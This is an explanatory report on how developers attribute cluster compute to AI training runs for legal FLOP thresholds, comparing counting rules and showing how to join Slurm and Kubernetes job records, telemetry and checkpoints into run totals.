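# Attributing Cluster Compute to Individual AI Training Runs

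## Compute thresholds and the records a cluster keeps

Compute attribution means determining how many arithmetic operations went into training each of a developer's AI models. Several laws impose duties once a model's training passes a set number of operations, and some developers have similar rules of their own. Developers train models on clusters of thousands of chips. The clusters log who used which machines and for how long, and the chips report readings of their own activity. These records don't include the number of operations used to train a particular model, so the developer has to calculate it to know whether the model has passed a threshold.

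### Operations, jobs and runs

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One such operation is, for instance, an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. American statutes also count operations on whole numbers, and FLOP can refer to both kinds. A FLOP count is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. Chip makers advertise FLOP/s, but legal thresholds are set in total FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares a FLOP count to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

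An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI training, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU) such as Nvidia's H100. Many teams may share one cluster of accelerators, so a program called a scheduler divides the machines among them. A job is one request for machines that the scheduler accepts, runs and logs. The log entry typically lists the account that made the request, the number of machines, and the job's start and stop times.

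Long jobs rarely run without interruption. A chip may fail, or the scheduler may reassign the machines to more urgent work, which is called preemption. Each uninterrupted stretch of execution is an attempt. The next attempt can resume from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the rest of the training state. A training run consists of all the attempts, whether in one job or many, that together take one set of weights from a starting point to an end point.

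Most models go through several training runs. Pretraining comes first and teaches the model general abilities from a very large, varied dataset. Later stages include fine-tuning on narrower data and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Each later run starts from a checkpoint of an earlier one, and the chain of checkpoints behind a finished model is called its lineage.

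### The thresholds in force

Legislators chose to count operations because the total roughly indicates what a model can do. Researchers have found fairly steady mathematical relationships, called scaling laws, in which a model's error on unseen data falls as developers use more compute to train a larger model on more data. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which showed almost no skill at arithmetic in its smaller versions and then improved abruptly at about 2×10^22 FLOP. The count is also convenient to administer because, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out, it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The same guidelines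 call compute an "imperfect proxy". One reason is that algorithms improve. Research cited in the law-journal article found that these improvements are equivalent to doubling the training compute every nine months, so increasingly capable models can fall below a fixed threshold. The article therefore treats a threshold as a filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. That is a sensible use, but it requires someone to add up each model's compute.

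The lowest legal compute figure in force is 10^23 FLOP, which the European Commission uses to help identify "general-purpose" models, those able to perform a wide range of tasks, under the European Union's AI Act. The Act's definition of such models contains no compute figure, but under one of its recitals (the explanatory passages that precede the articles), a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. Training a model of that size typically takes roughly 10^23 FLOP, so the Commission treats a model as indicatively general-purpose if it used more than that and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the category even at 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually general model can qualify with less than 10^23.

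The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities matching the most advanced models, and so classes it as a model "with systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate the model, work to reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and intrusion. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that the model will pass it. The provider may argue in that notice that its model is an exception, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the argument.

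The guidelines say that the notice should give the compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it, including any approximations. A provider whose estimate is below 10^25 should still track its actual and expected compute closely, during training and for the rest of the model's life. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission can also change the threshold through secondary legislation. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still gave the threshold as 10^25 and cited a recommendation to raise it to 10^26.

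American states use the higher threshold. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. That total expressly includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it begins training with the intention of using that much compute, so it cannot wait for the final total to determine its status. Frontier developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish, and follow, a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The bill has no equivalent of the European two-week notice.

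New York has adopted nearly the same definition in its amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments removed the original version's $100 million minimum compute cost and its coverage of distilled models, which are trained to reproduce a frontier model's behaviour. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), work done after pretraining can push a model over 10^26 even if pretraining alone did not.

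In July 2026, Illinois became the third state to enact a frontier AI safety law. The law uses the same 10^26 threshold as the other two and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), takes effect on the same day as New York's. Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires an independent outside auditor to check compliance every year, a requirement that Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) highlights.

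These numbers could change. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The State of California tells the department to consider whether developers could determine their status before training begins, how complicated the determination would be, and whether outsiders could verify it. Congress could also override the state laws. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would also override them and would give the federal government power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (September 2026). Cooley notes that the California and New York laws stand until Congress or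 a court acts. In late October, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still described all three states' laws as the ones governing the most powerful models.

The federal government once had its own compute thresholds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required reports from developers whose training runs passed a set total number of operations. It also covered cloud companies whose clusters passed a set speed. Ansari puts the cluster threshold at 10^20 operations per second, with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

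### An example model

The worked examples throughout use the same invented model, a dense language model with 200 billion parameters (also called weights). "Dense" means that it uses all its parameters to process every piece of text. The developer pretrains the model on 20,000 H100s for 70 days, continues pretraining on further data, and finishes with reinforcement learning.

| Stage | Compute (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
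|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.8×10^25 | 4.8×10^25 |
| Continued pretraining | 1.8×10^25 | 6.6×10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.0×10^25 | 8.6×10^25 |

If pretraining goes at a steady pace, the model passes the European 10^23 FLOP indicator in under four hours and the 10^25 threshold on the fifteenth day. It ends 1.4×10^25 FLOP short of 10^26, so California, New York and Illinois would not class it as a frontier model.

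That margin of 1.4×10^25 FLOP is thin. The same cluster would use it up in about twenty days at its pretraining pace, and each of the two later stages took more compute than that. If the developer had overlooked a fourth stage the size of the continued pretraining, it would be wrong about whether the state laws apply. The 8.6×10^25 total also doesn't appear in any log. For pretraining, the scheduler's records would show something like 33.6 million accelerator-hours (20,000 chips × 70 days × 24 hours), probably spread over many jobs and mixed in with the cluster's other work.

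### How a run passes a threshold unnoticed

These laws allow a developer to set a lower threshold for itself, which is useful because a developer that first examines a model's risks at the legal threshold has no time left to prepare and no room for error in its compute count. Ansari describes a similar proposal for cloud companies, which would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold without looking at the customer's data or code. A developer can do the same on its own cluster, where it can also inspect the data and code.

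Suppose the developer of the example model sends any run above 5×10^25 FLOP to an internal safety review. Pretraining uses 4.8×10^25 FLOP, and continued pretraining and reinforcement learning each use far less. A check that looks at one run at a time would never trigger a review, even though the model's total compute passed 5×10^25 FLOP about a ninth of the way through continued pretraining. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, for example if three teams work months apart and each uses its own compute account. A single run can also be split in the records if an engineer restarts it under a new job name after a failure and the monitoring software treats the rest of the run as a new project.

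Missing labels cause a similar problem. A job with a name like "test-14", submitted under a general research account, may be a throwaway experiment or three weeks of a flagship model's training. Unless someone links it to a training run, its compute doesn't count toward any model.

Hardware data only partly solves the attribution problem. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, accelerator types, power draw and network traffic for billing and other business purposes, and Ansari rates this the most readily available layer of monitoring. But each company sees only its own machines, so neither party sees all of a run split between two providers, or between a provider and the developer's own building. Software can recognise AI training from such signals, with 95% accuracy across ten model designs in one set of tests, though no one has tested it systematically against users who disguise their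 work. H100s also contain counters that track the operations each chip performs. Neither the software nor the counters identify which model was being trained.

Ansari finds that the EU Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary arrangements all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that regulators have no independent technical means of checking whether a figure is accurate or whether a developer has disclosed every relevant run. The Illinois audit may help to a limited extent. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as it stood before final passage, requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor. A company that miscounted its compute and concluded that it had no frontier model would therefore have no auditor to correct the error.

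The count depends on the developer's own records and on how well it links them. The scheduler's log shows which jobs used which accelerators and for how long. If two jobs shared a machine, the developer has to divide the machine's time between them. Checkpoints and job labels then tie jobs to a run, including failed attempts and the work that later attempts repeated. The developer converts the run's machine time into operations using the chips' readings, and can check the result against a separate calculation from the model's design. Lineage records tie runs to a model, which gives a total to compare with the threshold. A mistake at any of these steps can make the total wrong, and so can misjudging which computation the threshold covers.

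## Deciding which computation counts

A developer has to decide which computation to count in a model's total before measuring anything, because the same logs can produce several totals. Suppose that in one week a cluster trains a version of the model that the team later drops, generates training text with an older model, and runs safety tests on a checkpoint. The scheduler logs all three jobs as machine hours. The developer could measure those hours more precisely and still not know which to include in the finished model's total.

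California Senate Bill 53 lists the training stages that count toward the compute total, but it has no rule for work that the chips repeat, abandoned versions of the model, failed experiments, training data that other models wrote, helper models, evaluations, or training meant only to make the model safer. The EU's AI Act goes slightly further, with a recital that includes activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model produced). Most of the items on the list remain unsettled, and four documents from 2024 and 2025 treat them differently.

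### Four sets of counting rules

The earliest rules for what to count come from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. Its *Issue Brief* of May 2024 counts only operations that add something to the finished model. It leaves out recomputation, in which chips repeat part of an earlier calculation to avoid storing the result, because this saves memory but adds no capability. It also leaves out discarded branches, which are versions of a model that the developer trains for a while and then abandons. Its reason is that the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from them. The brief is short and has no rule for synthetic data, helper models, evaluations or safety training.

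The European Commission says in the annex to its July 2025 guidelines that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. These include recomputation and work that improves the model only through lessons people learn, such as a failed experiment whose results the team discards. This count applies to the 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 indicator, the Commission includes only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's weights, so one model can have two correct totals under the same guidelines.

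In April 2025, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) proposed leaving out everything that happens before the main pretraining run, including small test runs and the search for good training settings. Less than three months later, the final version replaced that cut-off with a test of whether the work contributed to capabilities. It also added explicit exceptions for recomputation and for training certain helper models, which the draft's passage on what to count had not mentioned. The Commission warns that the list of exceptions may change again. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can enforce the obligations with fines from 2 August 2026.

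*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The study doesn't represent the Commission's position, which differs on synthetic data.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes the broadest rule, which is to count everything a developer spends on developing a model. The two main exemptions are for models and datasets that other organisations have released openly, and for work that only reduces risks to society.

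In the table, "in" means that the developer adds the computation to the model's total.

| Item | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Out | Out | Not named | In |
| Discarded branches | Out | Not named; out if only people learnt from them | Out | In |
| Failed experiments | Not named, except as discarded branches | Out if only people learnt from them | Out | In, with a grey area for basic research |
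| Private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Not named | In | Out if other models could reuse it | In |
| Teacher models in distillation | Not named | Training out | Training out, use in | In, unless others released them openly |
| Reward models | Not named | Training out | Training usually out; use in if it depends on the model in training | In |
| Evaluations | Not named | Out if purely diagnostic | Out | In, unless only for safety |
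| Safety-only training | Not named | In | In | Out, with a written justification |
| Number format | All equal | All equal | All equal | Not named |

Some of these entries follow from a general rule rather than an explicit statement. For instance, the Commission never mentions safety-only training, but it counts all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, and safety training changes the parameters.

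Number format causes the least trouble. Chips can store a number in 32 bits, 16 bits or fewer, and halving the bits typically doubles the speed. If operations in shorter formats counted for less, a developer could lower its total by choosing one, although Erben and colleagues report that at the same FLOP count a model trained in 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained in 16. For experimental models with one-bit weights, they recommend counting the operations actually performed, but they base their suggested correction, a reduction of about 38 times, on the energy those operations use rather than their number. A developer that follows the equal-counting rule should ignore this correction.

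### Synthetic data

The European Commission and its outside experts disagree most clearly about training data that a developer generates privately. The Commission counts the computation used to generate this data, including any samples the developer rejects. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. The Commission doesn't count the computation behind publicly accessible synthetic data, since a developer may be unable to distinguish that data from other public text.

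Erben and colleagues would leave synthetic data out of the compute total if another model could reuse it. They compare it to text by human authors, which also has value outside a single training run and adds nothing to the total. They also note that an auditor can't easily tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote, or which model wrote them. One public dataset, Ultrafeedback, used 17 models, many of them from companies that hadn't disclosed their compute. The share of generated examples that are rejected also varies, so two identical training examples may have taken very different amounts of computation to produce.

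These are good reasons to expect errors, but they apply mainly to data from outside. A developer that generates data on its own cluster has those jobs in its logs. The AI Act's recital also lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, a conflict that Erben and colleagues acknowledge. A developer that left it out would therefore be relying on advice that the Commission didn't take.

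Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 model took compute equal to about 25% of the model's pretraining budget, though Epoch calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. The estimate appears in an essay Epoch wrote with the team behind a Google DeepMind policy newsletter.

Under the rule for public data, a developer could also generate a dataset privately, train on it, and then publish it. Because the guidelines don't say when the data must be public, the developer might claim that the computation no longer counts. Casper and colleagues anticipate this problem in their own exemption for open resources. They suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released shortly before the model's development began, for example within six months. Without that condition, a company could publish a partly trained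 model, resume training it, and restart the count from zero.

Erben and colleagues would, however, count the computation used to generate data that depends on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learnt the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching through possible continuations took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP per move, while training on the resulting move took about 10^11 FLOP. Counting only the training would leave out more than 99% of the computation. The positions were useful because they reflected what the program could do at that moment, and they would have been much less useful to another model. Reinforcement learning for language models is similar when the model keeps producing new answers and learning from them.

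### Teachers, reward models and evaluations

Distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a stronger "teacher", takes computation to train the teacher, run it to produce outputs, and train the student. All four rule sets would count the student's training. The Commission excludes the teacher's training, even if the teacher is an earlier version of the student. It doesn't directly address running the teacher, but a private teacher's text is private synthetic data, so the sensible reading is that the computation used to generate it counts. Erben and colleagues also exclude the teacher's training and count the other two if the teacher stays fixed while the student trains.

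One reason to leave out the teacher's training compute is that a teacher may have many students, and adding its full compute to each would count the same operations many times. A large teacher should also have its own total. But without the teacher's compute, the student's total is a poor guide to what the student can do. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and used 3% of the compute.

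Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that when a developer reuses a model in this way, regulators should assume a compute saving of up to about tenfold and raise the student's total to match. A distilled model that took 2×10^25 FLOP could then count as if it had taken 2×10^26. This correction addresses the real concern, capability, but the corrected number is no longer a count of operations and can't be confirmed from logs. Pistillo and Villalobos also caution that the estimates of compute savings come from experiments that weren't designed to measure them. Developers can't sensibly apply the correction on their own, but they can record that a model is a student and which teacher it used.

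A reward model produces the scores that guide another model's reinforcement learning. The Commission leaves out the compute used to train the reward model. Its annex doesn't mention the compute used to run the reward model, but the general rule would seem to include it, since the scores contribute to the other model's capabilities. The Forum's brief says that a chat model and a separately trained safety filter are two models, each with its own compute. By the same logic, a reward model would have its own total. Erben and colleagues make an exception where two models improve each other during training. They count the compute for both training and using the second model, because each model helps shape the other's weights.

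How much this matters depends on the training method. Erben and colleagues estimated the compute for one form of preference training on Tülu 405B, an openly documented language model. The training step took about 5×10^20 FLOP, including the passes it needed through a frozen copy of the model. Training the original model had taken about 4×10^25 FLOP, roughly 80,000 times as much. Epoch AI describes uses of reward models that take much more compute, in which a laboratory may generate millions of answers to build one reward model, but it gives no total. A developer therefore has to measure the compute its own method uses.

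The Commission does not count purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations that only test the model. This includes red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. If the developer then trains on the model's answers from those tests, the work is no longer purely diagnostic, and any private answers become synthetic data.

### The dispute over exclusions

The Forum and the Commission justify most of their exclusions on the grounds that the work doesn't reach the final weights. Casper and colleagues reply that developers with an incentive to report a low number will move work into exempt categories. They argue that the Forum's exclusion of recomputation and discarded branches would let developers leave out a substantial part of development. For example, a team that trains several versions and releases the best one needed the others to make that choice.

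Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model whose developer reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. That figure didn't include the training of R1, another DeepSeek model from which V3 had partly learnt. Casper and colleagues conclude that the real cost was much higher. The example shows how a developer can publish an accurate figure that leaves out much of the work, but it doesn't show how much was missing, because DeepSeek hadn't reported R1's development costs and the figure was in dollars rather than FLOP. The Commission's guidelines still permit the same omission, since they leave out the training of teacher models such as R1.

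Epoch AI makes a related criticism of counts that include only pretraining and post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining). When legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute, so these counts were nearly complete. Developers have since put more compute into distillation, synthetic data and reward models, which these counts miss. The counts also treat all operations as equally useful. Epoch believes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, with extra training that probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. o1 scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. Changing which categories are counted would not fix this second problem, because the total already included the extra training.

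Epoch's published estimates use the narrow count. Pistillo and Villalobos relied on its database when they wrote that about 20 models appeared to have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and a broader count would probably have given a higher number. A developer that compares its own total with public estimates therefore needs a narrow total for the comparison, even if the law requires a broader one.

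Counting everything is difficult in practice because most of a developer's research compute doesn't belong to any one model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' spending on the final training of their released models with their total spending on research compute. Final training made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI in 2024, and about 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies, over roughly the following year. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

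If operations followed the same proportions, counting everything would multiply the example model's 8.6×10^25 FLOP by roughly four to ten, for a total of about 3.8×10^26 to 9×10^26. That is probably too high because, as Denain and Wu point out, experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so each dollar buys fewer operations. But even a much smaller multiplier would put the model above 10^26.

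The developer would then have to divide this research among its models. An experiment from last year may have improved three of them, and any split would be arbitrary. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is inevitable. Counting this research would also make the total a worse guide to capability in one respect. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the leaders can skip much of the experimentation by learning from a leader's results. If so, it could build an equally capable model with a much lower total than the leader's.

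The workable part of the proposal is the itemised report that Casper and colleagues want from developers, justifying every exemption and estimate. A regulator could use it to check whether an exempt category had grown suspiciously large. The report doesn't depend on counting everything toward the threshold, because a developer can leave a discarded branch out of the official total and still disclose how much compute it used.

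The exemption for safety work is harder to defend. Casper and colleagues don't want a compute threshold to discourage safety work such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. But Erben and colleagues warn that safety training can also improve capabilities and that the two are often hard to separate. The exemption may also exclude little compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, took about 1% as much compute as pretraining for Meta's Llama 3 405B, and safety examples would be only part of that. The exemption would therefore rarely keep a developer below a threshold, but the developer would have to justify a difficult judgement each time it claimed the exemption. Large-scale reinforcement learning for safety could use enough compute to make the exemption matter more.

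### The example model under each rule

The example model's three training stages used 8.6×10^25 FLOP. Suppose that the developer's records also show the following work:

- a discarded branch of pretraining, which used 1.0×10^25 FLOP;
- private synthetic data from one of the developer's older models, including rejected samples, which used 0.6×10^25 FLOP;
- recomputation during the three stages, which used 2.6×10^25 FLOP.

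The synthetic data is ordinary text that other models could reuse, and nothing from the discarded branch went into the final weights or the training data.

| Rule | Added to the 8.6×10^25 FLOP | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Nothing, or the synthetic data, which the brief doesn't mention | 8.6×10^25 or 9.2×10^25 |
| European Commission | Synthetic data | 9.2×10^25 |
| Erben and colleagues | Nothing, assuming that recomputation stays out | 8.6×10^25 |
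| Casper and colleagues | All three | 12.8×10^25 |

All of these totals are far above 10^25 FLOP, so the choice of what to count doesn't affect the model's status in the EU. It does determine whether the model exceeds the American threshold of 10^26. The total under the Commission's rules is 0.8×10^25 FLOP below that threshold, while the total with everything counted is 2.8×10^25 above it. Adding only recomputation to the Commission's total would bring it to 11.2×10^25, and adding only the discarded branch and the synthetic data would bring it to 10.2×10^25, so either addition would put the model over the threshold.

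The Commission's rules don't govern the American threshold, and California's statute doesn't supply its own. The statute's wording could support counting recomputation or excluding it. It refers to a model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and the chips do perform the repeated operations during training, but those operations add nothing to the capabilities the law is meant to address. The synthetic data and the discarded branch fit less naturally, because neither is part of the original training run or a modification of an earlier model. But under the statute the total "shall include" the listed stages, which doesn't clearly rule out others. The coming recommendations from California's Department of Technology could address the gap. Until the gap is closed, the developer needs a written interpretation, preferably before training starts, because its legal status depends on the compute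 it intends to use.

### Logging first and applying the rule afterwards

The developer should log every category of work separately, whether or not the current rule counts it, and calculate each total from those records. If engineers record only what counts today, they may not be able to reconstruct the rest when the rule changes or another jurisdiction applies a different one.

Each job therefore needs a label for its purpose, such as training, data generation, evaluation or experiment. A label of "excluded" would be much less useful, because that decision may change. A branch that the team abandoned in March could supply weights or training data to the final model in June, and its computation would then count under the Commission's rules. The record should make it possible to find the branch and reclassify it.

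Some categories need details that the scheduler doesn't store:

| Category | What to record |
|---|---|
| Recomputation | The training setting that controls which calculations the chips repeat, and every change to it |
| Synthetic data | The model that wrote it, the amount generated, the amount kept, and the date of any publication |
| Teacher and reward models | Their training and their use as separate entries, and the models they helped to train |
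| Evaluations | Whether any of the outputs later became training data |
| Safety-only training | The reason for believing that it doesn't improve capabilities, written at the time |

Teams often delete rejected samples to save storage. The developer can delete the text as long as it keeps a count of everything the model generated. If the example developer kept only one sample in ten and lost the record of the others, it might enter 0.06×10^25 FLOP for synthetic data instead of 0.6×10^25.

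Once these entries are recorded, applying a counting rule means adding up the categories it includes. The developer can use the same records to calculate 9.2×10^25 for the Commission and 12.8×10^25 for an internal review, and show which entries account for the difference.

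## Linking scheduler jobs to a training run

A purpose label such as "training" doesn't identify which weights a job trained, and schedulers don't record that. The developer has to work it out by joining the scheduler's records to telemetry (the readings that accelerators report about themselves) and to whatever the training software recorded about its checkpoints.

### What schedulers record

Two widely used schedulers are Slurm and Kubernetes. Slurm comes from scientific supercomputing, and the company SchedMD maintains it. Kubernetes is a general system for running software across many machines. It runs work in pods, each of which holds one or more programs on a single machine. Both systems call a machine a node, and a node in an AI cluster often has four or eight accelerators.

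| | Slurm | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Job number, step number, and an identifier for each execution | Job name and namespace, and a unique identifier (UID) |
| Owner | User and account | Namespace and labels |
| Machines | List of nodes, and the number of accelerators if tracking is on | Each pod's node, and the accelerators it requested |
| Time | Start and end | Start and completion |
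| Outcome | End state (completed, timed out, node failure and so on) and exit code | Number of pods that succeeded and failed |
| Room for a run identifier | A comment, and a free-text key called WCKey | Labels and annotations |

A step is one program launch inside a Slurm job. Steps have their own entries in the log, so adding the job and step entries together counts the same machine time twice.

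SchedMD's *sacct*, the manual page for the command that prints Slurm's records, lists more than a hundred fields, but none is for a model, its weights or a checkpoint. The closest are the job's working directory and the command that submitted it, which may contain a run's name. The fields also don't identify which accelerators a job used, so if it had two of a node's eight accelerators, the record gives only the node and the number two.

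Even the number of accelerators can be missing from Slurm's records. In the SchedMD support ticket *sacct cannot print GPU usage information* (2021), an administrator could see the GPU assigned to a running job but couldn't find it in the database afterwards. SchedMD replied that Slurm stores accelerator counts only if the administrator lists accelerators among the resources to track. According to SchedMD's *Trackable RESources (TRES)*, if a cluster lists only a particular chip model, Slurm doesn't account for requests for a GPU that don't name a model.

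Job records can also disappear. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* describes settings that delete them after a set period, such as twelve months, with the option to archive them first. Slurm also starts to drop records if its database is offline long enough for the queue of waiting records to fill up. Kubernetes' *Automatic Cleanup for Finished Jobs* describes a timer that deletes a finished job and its pods. A model released this year may descend from a run that began two years ago, so the developer should copy the records to permanent storage before they are deleted.

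### Joining three jobs

Suppose the developer of the example model looks up three jobs from the first days of pretraining. One of them ran twice because a node failed and Slurm requeued it.

| Record | Job name | Run tag | Accelerators × hours | Checkpoint loaded | Last checkpoint saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 7001, first execution | pretrain | P1 | 20,000 × 96 | None | P1, step 8,000 |
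| Job 7001, second execution | pretrain | P1 | 20,000 × 60 | P1, step 8,000 | P1, step 13,000 |
| Job 7020 | test-14 | None | 20,000 × 48 | P1, step 13,000 | P1, step 17,000 |
| Job 7033 | pretrain | P1 | 1,000 × 24 | P1, step 13,000 | lr-test, step 13,100 |

The scheduler supplies everything up to the accelerator-hours, and the training software supplies the last two columns. (A training step here is one update of the weights, not a Slurm step.)

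The first step in linking jobs to a training run is to split each job into attempts. Slurm gives every execution of a job its own identifier, the SLUID, so job 7001, which ran twice, has two. But the sacct command prints only the latest record for each job number unless the user asks for duplicates. An export with the default settings would omit job 7001's first execution, which used 1.92 million accelerator-hours. Slurm also starts a new record when a job changes size partway through, and a separate identifier links these records. On Kubernetes, the replacement for a failed pod belongs to the same job, so the developer has to identify attempts from the pods' start and stop times. If a program restarts inside its pod, or a Slurm script relaunches training after a crash, the job's own entry shows one continuous period, and the developer needs the step entries or the training software's log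 to find the break.

The second step is to attach telemetry to each attempt. Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, did this for a month of work on Perlmutter, an American research supercomputer with 1,792 GPU nodes. Its monitoring system sampled every GPU's counters every ten seconds and stored the time, node and GPU number with each sample, but no job number. Cankur and colleagues matched each sample to the job that Slurm listed on that node at that time.

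Node and time are enough to identify a job on Perlmutter because Slurm there gives a job all four GPUs on a node, even if the user asks for fewer. On many other clusters, jobs can share a node. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) covers ten days on a Princeton University cluster where 95% of jobs asked for a single GPU and most nodes had four. A node and a time could match four different jobs there, so a developer with such a cluster also needs the GPU number.

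The Slurm job number is available in the job's environment settings while it runs, and a script can save it. AMD's *Slurm integration* provides scripts that read the list of GPUs from those settings and pass it to AMD's monitoring software. NVIDIA describes a similar method, in which the cluster starts recording GPU statistics under the Slurm job number when the job begins and stops when it ends. Pierre-Antoine Schnell described doing this at one site in the Slurm users' mailing list thread *How do you guys track which GPU is used by which job* (2024). Labelling data with the job number as it is recorded is more reliable than matching it to jobs afterwards, but it can't be done for jobs that have already finished. It also doesn't separate jobs that share one accelerator, so those need a rule for dividing the accelerator's usage between them.

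Third, the developer reads what the training software recorded about the attempt: the run identifier, the configuration, the code version, the checkpoint it loaded and the checkpoints it saved. The developer should record the checkpoint that the software actually loaded, because it may differ from the one named in the configuration. *Source code for olmo_core.train.trainer*, from the open-source language model training library OLMo-core, shows how this can happen. The program first looks for a checkpoint in the run's own save folder and continues the run if it finds one. Otherwise, it tries the "load path", which may point to a different run. If it finds no checkpoint there either, by default it logs a warning and trains from scratch.

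The last step is to group the attempts that continue training the same weights. Both executions of job 7001 belong to run P1. Job 7020 also belongs to P1, despite its name and missing tag, because it continued training P1's weights from step 13,000 to step 17,000 in the same folder. Job 7033 has P1's tag, presumably because somebody copied the submission script, but it trained a copy of P1's weights separately to test a learning rate. It is therefore a separate run with P1 as its parent.

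Run P1 has 4.08 million accelerator-hours so far. The example model's pretraining averages about 1.4×10^18 FLOP per accelerator-hour, so that is roughly 5.8×10^24 FLOP. Grouping by tag would have given 3.14 million hours, 23% too low even though it wrongly includes the test's hours.

An engineer might restart a run in a new folder and point the load path at the old one. Whether that counts as one run or two is a matter of convention, but it is reasonable to count it as one if the data order and training schedule continue unchanged. The model's total compute is the same either way, as long as the developer records the link between the two folders.

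### Where the run identifier comes from

The developer can require a run identifier when someone submits a job. In Slurm, the natural place for it is the WCKey, and administrators can stop people from using keys without permission. On Kubernetes, an administrator can install a program that inspects each new job and fills in or rejects its labels. The requirement covers every job, whatever software it runs, and the developer can hold a job for review because the identifier exists before the job starts. It adds work for researchers, who must register a run before its first job and choose a tag for every small experiment.

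Tagging fails when people fill in the field without thinking. *Slurm accounting*, a guide from the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), explains that each user can have a default key, which Slurm applies when the user gives none. Every job then has a tag, but many of the tags are meaningless. Copied scripts cause the opposite fault, as with job 7033. According to SchedMD, authorised staff can change a job's key or comment afterwards, so they can fix mistakes. They could also move a job out of a run that is close to a threshold, so the developer should keep a history of the changes.

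The training framework, the software library that runs the training loop, can write the identifier instead. It can record exactly which checkpoint it loaded, and existing frameworks already record much of the other information needed. NVIDIA's *bridge.training.state*, a documentation page for one such framework, lists the step, the number of training samples consumed and the operations so far among the values the framework saves. The framework can also create or resume an entry in MLflow, a tool for tracking experiments. That entry makes a good run identifier as long as engineers resume it after a failure, because creating a new entry would record one run as two.

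The main problem is incomplete coverage, because somebody has to adapt each training codebase. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 20% of workloads on a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters reported through the company's logging tool. The tool collected efficiency figures rather than run identifiers, but logging run identifiers requires the same kind of code change. A developer with one main pretraining codebase would probably get better coverage of its largest runs than of its other workloads.

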